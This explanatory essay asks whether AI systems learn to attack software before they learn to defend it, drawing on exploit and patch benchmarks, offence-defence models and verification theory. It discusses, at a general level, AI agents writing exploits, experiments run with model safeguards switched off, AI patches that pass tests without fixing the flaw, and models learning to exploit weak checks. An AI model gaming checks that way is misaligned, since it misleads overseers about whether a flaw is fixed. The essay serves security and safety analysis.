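# Why destructive capabilities may emerge earlier than protective ones in AI systems

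## What it means for attack to come before defence

AI systems may become able to do harm at a lower level of general capability than they need to protect against it. Most people who make this claim are thinking of computer security, where a model might learn to break into programs before any model can repair them properly. Others have the same worry about persuasion and biology. If the claim holds, a new ability brings a period when attackers have a working tool and defenders don't yet have theirs. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that release decisions depend partly on which side a model helps more, so this gap would affect when a company should release a new model.

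### One flaw, two tasks

Lunary is a web platform for people who build software on top of AI models. One version of it deleted a project when a user asked, without checking that the user had any right to it, so one customer could delete another's work. A mistake like this is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of such flaws, defines the term more broadly on its page *Vulnerability* to include bad settings and unexpected interactions between systems as well as errors in code.

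*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) turned the Lunary flaw into two tests for AI agents. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command until it hands in its work. In one test, the agent gets a description of the flaw and one user's login, and has to produce an exploit, which is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, in this case the deletion of another user's project. In the other test, the agent has to write a patch, a change to the software meant to remove the vulnerability. One successful agent added a single condition to the line that deletes projects, so that it deletes only projects belonging to the user's own organisation. Exploiting the flaw and patching it are a matched pair, meaning an attacking task and the protective task that counters it.

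Exploits and patches need different verifiers, which are procedures for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues grade an exploit by running it against the flawed program and checking the database to see whether the project was deleted. They then run it against a repaired version, where it must fail. They grade a patch by applying it, confirming that a known exploit no longer works, and testing whether people can still register, log in and manage their own projects. Grading an exploit involves no equivalent of that last test. Patches need it because one that disabled project deletion altogether would stop the exploit but also prevent users from deleting their own projects.

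The Lunary flaw was reported through a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. A flaw like this is a zero-day until the program's makers issue a patch. Reports often include a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real without gaining control of the program, often by crashing it. CERT/CC uses the phrase more loosely, for any worked example of an attack. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit is most of the work for many flaws, but it takes very little for Lunary's, because a request that deletes a test project will also delete a stranger's.

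### Three separate questions

"Attack comes before defence" can refer to three things. Capability order is the order in which successive AI models first do the two tasks of a matched pair reliably. Deployment order is the order in which people first use AI effectively for those tasks in the world, whatever models can do in tests. The offence-defence balance compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. The claim in this section is about capability order, though much of the argument about it draws on evidence about the other two.

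The offence-defence balance is the oldest of these ideas and comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio is better for the defender. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, repeats an old rule of thumb that an invading army must be three times the size of the army it attacks. If soldiers cost both sides the same, the ratio is 3. In software, the "territory" is control of a machine or its data.

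The ratio is hard to apply to computers. Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude, and that writers also use "the balance" to mean the damage attacks do, the stability of relations between states, or inconvenience such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. The cost ratio could at least be calculated in principle, and formal models, such as the one in Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), describe how the balance shifts as both sides invest more.

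Whether attack or defence is deployed first depends on habits and institutions as much as on models. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Even if a model writes flawless patches, they do little for a firm that doesn't install them. Security specialists call the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and widespread patching the "patch gap". *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. An attacker with such a model could attack during the patch gap even if AI had learned to repair that kind of flaw years earlier.

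The invented figures below, for two generations of a model, show how far the answers can come apart.

| Question | Earlier model | Later model | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability order: working exploits per 100 attempts | 85 | 95 | Attack, which is reliable one generation sooner |
| Capability order: complete repairs per 100 attempts | 50 | 90 | |
| Deployment order: who uses the model effectively | Software makers only | Software makers and criminals | Defence, which uses it first |
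| Balance: attacker's cost ÷ defender's cost | $2,000 ÷ $4,000 = 0.5 | $6,000 ÷ $2,000 = 3 | Attack at first, then defence |

If "reliably" means 80 successes in 100 attempts, the earlier model can reliably exploit flaws but only the later one can reliably repair them, so attack comes first in capability order. But the company behind the earlier model offers it only to software makers, whose engineers discard the bad half of its repairs and keep the rest. Criminals get nothing comparable until a generation later. By then the easy flaws are gone, an attacker has to search much longer for each one that remains, and the cost of an attack has tripled even though the attacker's tool is better than before. Different numbers could reverse any of these results. If the threshold for "reliably" drops to 50 in 100, the earlier model passes on both tasks and the table no longer shows a capability order.

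### Skills that serve both sides

Someone has to find a flaw, such as the one in Lunary, before anyone can exploit or repair it. A model's improvement at finding flaws is therefore not by itself evidence that it has become better at attack than at defence, or the reverse. In another BountyBench task, the agent gets the code with no hint about what is wrong and must find a flaw. It proves that it has found one by submitting an exploit that works on the current code and fails on a patched copy. The exploit is an attack, but people who do this work for bug bounties do it so that the owners can fix their software.

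Exploits also help defenders judge how severe a flaw is, decide which patches should come first and test whether a protective measure works, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) note in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of exploit writing. Patches can help attackers, because a patch shows what was wrong and where, and anyone who reads it can look for machines that have not installed it. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. It attributes the model's skill at doing so to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and says the same improvements make the model better at patching. If that is right, the two abilities should improve together, and which one becomes useful first will depend on how much of the shared skill each task requires.

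Attack and defence make different demands. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file server that should hand out files from one shared folder only. Several parts of the program may work out a file's location from what the user types, and each may fail to check that the location is inside the folder. An attacker needs to find only one such part, while a defender has to find and fix them all without turning off downloads, which are the server's purpose. A test of "finding flaws" can therefore be closer to a test of attack or of defence, depending on whether it counts the flaws an agent found or the programs in which it missed none.

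### Where the bar stands

Saying that one ability came earlier than another means comparing the dates when AI systems reached a set level of performance on each of two tasks, and someone has to choose both levels.

Crashing a program is a low bar for an attack. Many vulnerabilities are errors in how a program handles memory, and an input that triggers one will often make the program stop. Gaining control is harder, because the attacker has to make the program run commands of their choosing despite protections that developers have added to operating systems and browsers over decades. Wang and colleagues test this step. Their agents start with an input that already triggers the flaw, and the strongest agent turned 157 of 898 such inputs into working exploits.

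Setting a higher threshold for an ability can delay its apparent arrival by a whole generation of models. Anthropic ran several models on roughly 7,000 entry points in software projects and sorted the results into five tiers, from a simple crash to full control. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the lowest tier at least 150 times but the third tier only once. Mythos Preview took full control of ten separate, fully patched programs. The ability to attack this software therefore dates to Mythos Preview if an attack requires full control, but Opus 4.6 already had it if a crash is enough.

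Repair can also be held to a low standard, which is to stop one particular crash. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, illustrate the problem with this standard using a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. When a call passes 15 or more values, the compiler should bundle them into a single list, but for one kind of statement it used the wrong cut-off and left them separate. The virtual machine then mistook an ordinary value for the address of a list, read memory it should not have read, and crashed. The developers of mruby corrected the cut-off in the compiler. An AI agent left the compiler unchanged and added a check where the virtual machine had crashed. This stopped that crash, but other parts of the virtual machine that read values in the same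 way could still fail, and some programs that had never crashed could still silently produce wrong answers.

A grader who reruns only the original crashing input would pass that patch. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the best three of 11 agents passed more than 97% of tasks by this standard. Their pass rates fell to between 75 and 82% when a patch had to withstand several related inputs, and to about 50% when the program also had to keep behaving as intended. Heldt and colleagues checked software while agents were defending it, and in 92 of 524 cases where the original exploit had stopped working, a different one succeeded. A stricter standard can also remove an apparent lead for defence. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) examines contests in which AI agents attack and defend machines against live opponents. When a defence counted only if it also kept the service running, the difference between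 the success rates of defence and initial break-in was not statistically significant.

A careless choice of success thresholds can decide in advance whether attack or defence seems to come first. Attack will almost certainly seem to come first if crashing a program is compared with repairing it completely, but defence probably will if taking control of the program is compared with suppressing a single crash. A fairer comparison would set both thresholds where the result starts to matter to someone, so that the attacker must gain something of value and the repaired program must resist other attacks on the same flaw while still doing its job. Even then, the two tasks are not measured on the same scale. Heldt and colleagues built each of their pairs around a single flaw and still warn against reading the gap between an attack score and a repair score as a measured advantage in capability, because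 the criteria for success differ.

### Evidence for and against

The best support for the claim would come from testing several generations of models on the same matched pairs of attack and repair tasks, with the standards for reliable attack and reliable repair fixed beforehand. Attack would have to become reliable first for most kinds of flaw. The models that could attack but not yet repair would also have to be less capable in general than those that could do both, since the claim is about the level of general capability each task needs. A single model that exploits flaws it cannot repair fits the claim, but a later or differently trained model might show the opposite. Results from software alone would not show whether the claim holds for persuasion or biology.

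The claim would be weaker if repair became reliable first, if the two arrived together, or if the order kept changing from one kind of flaw to the next. There are signs of this last pattern in the five unpublished software environments that Heldt and colleagues used, where repair scored higher in two and attack in three. A gap in scores might also reflect refusals rather than ability, because many models refuse requests that look like hacking. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a refusal as a failed repair, whereas Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on exploits with the models' safeguards switched off. Comparing the two sets of results directly would therefore make attack look stronger, relative to defence, than it is.

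Reports of real-world attacks are harder to interpret than laboratory results. A wave of AI-assisted break-ins could mean that models learned to attack before they learned to defend, or only that criminals adopted new tools faster than hospitals and small firms did. A year with few break-ins would be just as ambiguous, because a few companies might still control the models best able to attack.

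## Theoretical models of attack and defence

The usual theoretical reason for expecting attack to come first is that an attacker needs only one open flaw, while a defender has to close them all, as with the file server described earlier. *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, gives this as the reason attackers have had the upper hand until now.

A hypothetical example shows how this would affect the order in which capabilities emerge. Suppose that a program has 50 flaws and that a model has the same chance of finding each one. To find at least one flaw in 80% of attempts, the model needs only about a 3% chance per flaw. To find all 50 in 80% of attempts, it needs about 99.6%. A steadily improving model would therefore become a reliable attacker long before it became a reliable defender. If the program has only one flaw, both tasks require the same 80% chance. The counting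 argument therefore applies to whole programs, and gives no reason to think that exploiting one known flaw, like Lunary's, is easier than patching it.

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave an early numerical model of attack and defence in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian has to stop him. The software has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, while Brian, who controls the commercial laboratories that evaluate software, can do 10 million. After a year Paddy has found one bug. Anderson credits Brian with 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. The stated rates in fact give Brian only about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which strengthens Anderson's point, since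 Brian does ten thousand times as much testing as Paddy and still almost certainly misses the one Paddy found.

Anderson saw some ways the attacker's advantage could shrink. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, though their combined effort is still far less than Brian's. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Designers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely, but Anderson doubted that software companies would do so, because it would make work harder for the developers who write applications for their systems.

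### What the argument assumes

Paddy's advantage depends on the two sides finding bugs independently. Lohn imagines a defending agent that finds and blocks a million possible weaknesses, and a weaker attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker may well find a weakness that the defender missed. But if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does, the defender will already have blocked every weakness the attacker finds.

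The argument also assumes that a single open flaw gives an attacker full access, when many systems put several barriers between an outsider and anything valuable. It further assumes that failed attacks have no consequences for the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With unlimited attempts, the attacker will eventually get in. But if 5% of failures expose the attacker and end the campaign, the chance of ever succeeding drops to about 17%. TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), a post on a security blog, reverses the usual slogan on these grounds, arguing that a defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding.

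One success may not be enough for an attacker. Lohn points out that attackers who want to stay inside a network may have to break in again each time defenders expel them, and that defenders can beat an attack with a deadline just by delaying it. The argument that one success is enough fits a thief who wants to copy one file better than a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years.

### More effort on both sides

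Brian loses because he finds such a small share of the bugs. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides search much harder. They measure the attacker's success by the number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold, counting every flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has not. A system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, and neither exceeds N, the attacker ends up with an average of

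A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. The fraction (N − D) / N is the share of flaws that the defender has missed.

In a system with ten flaws, where attacker and defender spend the same amount, growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When each side spends one unit, the attacker expects to find 0.9 zero-days, meaning flaws that the defender has missed. At five units each, the figure is 2.5, because the attacker has found half the flaws and the defender has missed half of those. It falls back to 0.9 at nine units and to zero at ten. The attacker's relative cost falls and then rises. To expect one zero-day, an attacker must spend 1.1 times as much as a defender who has spent one unit, 0.4 times as much as one who has spent five, and 1.1 times as much as one who has spent nine.

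Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern. First, attacks must fail at any point the defender has fully covered, just as an exploit fails once the flaw it uses is repaired. Second, a defender who spends enough must be able to cover every point. Third, at some lower level of spending, the attacker must be able to reach points that the defender has covered thinly. Fourth, the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing otherwise.

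They find the same pattern in land war, where a small army leaves gaps in a long front and a large one can fill them. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, plausibly because of the cost, and Germany went round it. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that the defender can cover every point. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. More spending on both sides therefore makes things worse for the target, unless the defender can deploy interceptors densely enough to stop every missile, and interceptors packed that closely would interfere with one another.

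In this model, better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort. If both sides get them, AI helps attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe are more cautious about the short term, because automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which favours defence from the start. Their simple model excludes this possibility by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. It also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. They report that the basic mechanism still holds when they relax the assumptions about correlation and effort.

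However, the model reaches its later phase only if the defender invests in security. Murphy and Stone argue that many firms spend little on it because they don't expect to be attacked. If D stays near zero, better tools give the attacker more zero-days at every step.

### A worked example

An average of 0.9 zero-days sounds fairly safe, but one may be all the attacker needs. The following illustration therefore uses the chance that the attacker holds at least one. Each side finds each of N flaws with probability p, independently of the other, and the defender repairs everything it finds at once. For any one flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance that this happens for at least one of the N flaws is

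1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^N.

The table gives the results for 50 flaws, with two variations. In the slow-repair column, the defender has repaired only 90% of the flaws it knows about when the attack comes. In the overlap column, repair is instant, but for each flaw there is a 90% chance that the two searches have the same outcome, as they might if both sides ran the same model.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Instant repair, independent searches | Slow repair | Overlapping searches |
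|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 39% | 5% |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 72% |
| 0.99 | 39% | Nearly 100% | 5% |

If repair is instant and the two sides search independently, the risk rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts, but it falls very late. When both sides find 90% of the flaws, the attacker still has a 99% chance of holding at least one that the defender missed. The defender has to find 99.9% of the flaws to bring the risk back down to 5%.

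Slow repair can prevent the attacker's chance of holding a flaw from ever falling as both sides get better at finding flaws. If the defender has repaired a share r of the flaws it knows about, the attacker's chance of holding any given flaw is p(1 − rp). When r is a half or less, this chance keeps rising until p = 1, so every equal improvement in finding flaws helps the attacker. A flaw counts as repaired only once the patch is running on the machine under attack, so a long patch gap means slow repair.

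Overlap between the flaws each side finds greatly helps the defender, provided that the defender repairs them quickly. If both sides find exactly the same flaws and the defender repairs them instantly, the attacker has none left to exploit. But if p is 0.5 and the defender has repaired only 90% of the flaws both sides know, the attacker has a 92% chance of knowing at least one open flaw.

### Attacking a classifier and training a robust one

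Other theorists have compared how much computation attack and defence require. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) studies classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs of road signs into "stop" and "give way". An attacker tries to change the classifier's answer by altering an input so slightly that a person would disregard the change. A defender tries to train a classifier that no such change can fool.

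The attacker's problem is to decide whether any small change to a given input alters the classifier's answer. Marro and Lombardi prove that this is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network built from addition, multiplication by constants and an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. An attack is quick to check by running the classifier on the altered input. Finding one may be slow because these networks can imitate any logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Anyone who could always find attacks quickly could also quickly decide whether such a formula can ever be true, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that.

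The defender has to decide whether the network's parameters can be set so that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. Even a defender who was given the right parameters would have to rule out every possible attack, which is as hard as the attacker's problem. Marro and Lombardi prove that the defender's task is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class above NP. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, such problems would remain hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question in a single step. The result holds even if the defender wants to protect only one input.

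This is a worst-case result, which Marro and Lombardi prove by building networks that encode logical formulas. They don't ask whether training on real data would ever produce such networks. They cite work on a simpler family of classifiers for which a fast algorithm either finds an attack or proves that there is none. Their experiments also show that a worst-case bound may matter little in practice. Attacking is NP-hard, yet a pool of seven quick attack methods found successful changes that were on average only 2 to 5% larger than the smallest possible. One run of the pool took about eight hours on a single machine with an ordinary graphics card. The networks were small, with at most about 80,000 parameters. Still, if attacks can succeed despite NP-hardness, defence may also be feasible despite belonging to a harder class.

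Marro and Lombardi nonetheless expect the gap to matter. Logic problems with the same "there is a setting such that for every input" structure are much harder for real solvers than ordinary ones, and researchers have repeatedly broken published defences. Those defences may have failed for other reasons, some of which the paper lists. Attackers can probe the finished classifier and focus on one input at a time, while defenders have to cover a large range of inputs without making the classifier much less accurate.

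Defence can even become computationally easier than attack if the defender acts after training. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence, Counter-Attack, that leaves the trained classifier unchanged and runs its own attack on each input as it arrives. If a small change would alter the classifier's answer, the system flags the input for rejection or for a slower judge, such as a person. This catches an input altered by an attacker because the original, which gets a different answer, is within the same small distance. Running the defence is NP-hard in the worst case, but fooling it requires a larger change to the input, and finding one is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. However, the system would flag nearly every input to a fragile classifier. The theorem about training therefore covers only one way of defending. It describes how computing time grows with the size of the problem, not the level of general capability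 at which an AI system could attack or defend.

### Whether flaws run out

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defence can overtake attack only if defenders can use up the stock of flaws. One test is how often two searchers find the same flaw, which will be rare if the stock is huge. In 2019 the evidence suggested that it was. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2005 article by Eric Rescorla, who argued that when a defender finds a flaw, attackers are unlikely to have found it too, so defensive searching barely reduces the attackers' supply. They add that a 2017 RAND study, the most sophisticated on the question though not conclusive, supported his argument.

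AI tools seem to have changed this. The *Security bugs* page for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, now tells people reporting bugs to treat any they found with AI help as already public. In the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), says that reports to the team rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. He says the team now receives duplicates daily, which had never happened before. If "daily" means roughly one a day, between a tenth and a fifth of reports are duplicates.

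The overlap between two searches gives a reliable estimate of the total number of flaws only if the searches are independent. If two independent searchers find 100 flaws each and 20 are the same, each has found about a fifth of the flaws, so there are about 500 in total. People who run similar models on the same code find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so this calculation would make the total look smaller than it is. The Linux duplicates are therefore good evidence that searches overlap, but much weaker evidence that flaws are running out. They also come from people who report what they find, and the overlap with attackers who keep quiet could be different.

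Mozilla is confident that it is nearing the end of Firefox's security bugs. It fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs after a search with Claude Opus 4.6, and then 271 vulnerabilities after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview. Those figures could worry defenders as easily as reassure them. Part of the increase may come from a more extensive search, but the stronger model evidently found many bugs that the weaker one had missed, and a still stronger model might do the same. Mozilla replies that an elite human researcher could have found every one of these bugs. Firefox was designed in modules so that people could reason about it, and Mozilla thinks this limits how strange its flaws can be. On this view, there is a limit to what better models could find, and current models have nearly reached it. That limit may be much further off for other programs, few of which have had as much expert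 attention as Firefox.

A program with a finite number of flaws can still gain new ones. Murphy and Stone note that companies keep adding features, suppliers change the underlying code, and security fixes sometimes introduce flaws of their own. Suppose that a program gains ten flaws a month and its defenders remove half of all open flaws each month. The number of open flaws would eventually cycle between ten and twenty rather than fall to zero. Mozilla itself warns that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand, in which case flaws might multiply faster than models can find them.

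### Moving first and defending in layers

Defenders of private software have the source code and attackers often don't, but this helps defenders less than one might expect. In Anderson's model, the defender, Brian, has the full source code and still loses. With open-source programs, attackers have the code too, and Lohn points out that they can search it on their own machines without alerting anyone.

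Time before release helps the defender more. Murphy and Stone give the example of Google, which used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a database engine, before the faulty version reached the public. In the worked example, if p is 0.5 and the defender can run ten independent searches before anyone else sees the program, about one flaw in a thousand survives. The attacker's chance of finding an open flaw then falls from near certainty to about 2%. Ten runs of the same model would achieve less, since the model will miss some flaws every time, and an attacker who later gets a better model may find those. Early access therefore protects a program mainly against attackers whose tools are no better than the ones its makers used.

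Layers of protection force an attacker to succeed several times. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a confined process with few privileges, so attackers usually try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) illustrates the effect of layers with made-up probabilities. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1%. But if there are 100 separate routes to the same target, each with three such layers, the chance that at least one route works rises to about 9.5%. When some routes are weaker than others, the attacker's overall chance depends mostly on the weakest. In another example, a direct attack on a company's database has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, while stealing a developer's stored password through a fraudulent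 email has a chance of about one in 2,200.

Adding layers also helps little when each layer has many open flaws. In the worked example with p at 0.01, an attacker who needs an open flaw in each of two separate layers, with 50 flaws apiece, succeeds 15% of the time instead of 39%. With p at 0.5, the attacker is still almost certain to get through both. Some systems have only one layer at a critical point. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the servers of many websites. Those servers had to be open to the public, so attackers could use the flaw to read other users' private data directly from them.

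Where the layers hold, each one gives defenders another chance to notice the intruder. A firewall, an antivirus program and a monitor for unusual behaviour may each catch a different mistake. Lohn expects defence to gain if AI speeds up detection and expulsion more than an attacker's progress from layer to layer. But the number of attacks matters as well as their success rate. If AI halves the chance that any one attack succeeds but lets attackers launch three times as many, the number of break-ins rises by half.

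## Checking an attack and checking a defence

Attackers can also tell more easily than defenders whether they have succeeded. An agent that writes an exploit can run it to see at once whether it works. An agent that repairs a program can rerun the old exploit to confirm that it fails, but a different exploit might still succeed. If developers can train models more easily on tasks that a computer can check, this difference is another reason to expect models to learn attack before defence. Unlike the counting argument, this reason applies even to a program with a single known flaw.

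### The generation-verification gap

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with the attacks on classifiers described earlier. Another example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes language models that learned to recognise such routes accurately but could not produce them. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a system produces answers and how well it, or its verifier, tells right answers from wrong ones.

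Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap for a model f that generates answers and a model g that verifies them:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J(f) is the average quality of f's answers, and û_g is g's score for each answer. The function w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard", and f[w(û_g)] is f's output after the weighting. The gap is therefore the improvement from weighting the answers by the verifier's scores.

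Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 20 times. If the verifier accepts all 20 right answers and 20 of the 80 wrong ones, half of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The gap would be 0.8 with a perfect verifier and about zero with one that accepted answers at random.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for something close to the reverse. Its gap is the chance that at least one of K answers is right, minus the chance that the verifier picks a right one. A perfect verifier makes this gap zero. An AI repair tool with a wide gap in this sense would often write a good patch but fail to pick it out from the bad ones.

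Models do not always check better than they generate. Song and colleagues found that larger models gained from checking their own answers to maths problems, but the smallest models gained nothing, even though some of their answers were right. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult, open-ended maths problems, and each judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had originally got right.

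Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a similar order in factual knowledge. They taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and the models learned to confirm a fact before they learned to state it unprompted. But when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models often accepted both the old and new answers. So a model can be better at checking answers than generating them and still accept wrong ones.

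A verifier that works well for one generation of models may also work less well for the next. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that a verifier's ability to catch errors depends on the capability of the model that made them. Song and colleagues found that a given verifier improved a strong model's answers less than a weak model's. A strong model has less room to improve, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle.

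### Training and retrying with a verifier

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a verifier checks each one. The training program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then adjusts the model's parameters so that rewarded attempts become more likely. No person has to look at the attempts, so developers can repeat this cycle millions of times if each check takes little time and compute.

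In one common version, which Song and colleagues use as an example, a penalty discourages large changes in any one round. The ideal update multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 1, each round makes a passing answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to a failing one. A model that starts with a 2% success rate would reach 5% after one round, 29% after three and 75% after five. Real training only approximates this update, and a model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from.

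An automatic check is also useful after training, because an agent can keep trying until something passes. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Without a check, the agent would have about four good answers among the 200 but could not tell which they were.

This works only if the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that a model succeeds one time in ten on 20% of flaws and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still one in fifty, but 200 attempts at each flaw would produce exploits for only about 20% of them.

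Retrying can make up for some lack of skill. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, can match a version almost nine times its size on two sets of maths problems when a perfect verifier picks from its answers. If attackers have a reliable verifier and defenders don't, attackers could use a fairly weak model by having it try many times, while defenders would have to wait for a model that usually gets repairs right.

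*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines what happens when the verifier accepts some wrong answers. The researchers had models write short programs until one passed a set of tests, then ran the passing programs against a more thorough set. Weaker models' passing programs failed the thorough tests more often. For some of those models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o. When the researchers added a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

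The table shows the effect on the earlier example. With the flawed check, one attempt in fifty is good and passes, and another one in fifty is bad but also passes. The agent submits the first attempt that passes. The last column assumes the ideal training update described above.

| Check | Good answers from a single attempt | Good answers from up to 200 tries | Good answers from a single attempt after five rounds of training |
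|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only good answers | 2% | 98% | 75% |
| Accepts equal numbers of good and bad answers | 2% | 50% | 43% |

Retrying helps with the flawed check, but it cannot get past 50%. Training has the same limit, because it rewards bad answers that pass as much as good ones. Stroebl and colleagues warn that the problem could be worse in practice, since a model trained this way may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses.

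### What each side has to show

Running an exploit once can show that some input compromises a program, whereas the claim that a program is secure covers every possible input. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes the same contrast between testing, which can show that a bug exists, and proof, which can show that no input causes one.

Tests can prove a claim about every input only if they cover every input, which is feasible for very small programs but not for most others. A program that reads just 16 bytes has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. If a tester instead tries a million random inputs and none causes a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million random inputs would. But attackers can search for those rare inputs rather than choosing at random.

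Some attacks are much easier to check than others. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's security researchers concentrated on flaws in how programs handle memory because those are the easiest to confirm objectively. Standard tools detect the resulting crash or forbidden memory access whatever the program, so nobody has to write a new verifier for each program.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely set off those tools. The Lunary flaw is a logic bug. Nothing crashes when one customer deletes another's project, and the exploit counts as a success only because someone wrote a check for that particular deletion. An attacker looking for an unknown logic bug has to work out what the program was supposed to do, just as a defender does.

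Repair has automatic checks too, but they accept more wrong answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a paper on repeated attempts, notes that ordinary software tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can pass faulty code. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models, both since superseded, to repair six serious vulnerabilities, and in some runs let them revise their patches in response to an automatic validator. Across all the scenarios, few patches blocked every known route to the flaw without damaging the program's behaviour. Some patches passed the tests by adding fragile checks that left the underlying cause in place. By PatchBench's strictest standard, checking a patch by rerunning the original crash is about as unreliable as the flawed check in the table.

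Defenders can narrow this difference by combining several imperfect checks. Suppose a second check on the accepted patches in the table's second row rejects nine in ten of the bad ones and none of the good ones. The share of accepted patches that are good would then rise from 50% to about 91%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the idea on maths and reasoning problems and found that giving more weight to the more accurate verifiers worked better than a simple average. The gain depends on the checks making different mistakes, so a dozen tests that all replay the same exploit add very little.

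### Proof as a defence

The main reply to this argument is that defenders can use proofs instead of tests. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, and then proves that the program meets it. A proof can cover a vast number of inputs because it deals with them all together. For example, if a program reads item i from a list only after confirming that the list has an item i, no value of i can make it read outside the list. A fairly small program called a proof checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones.

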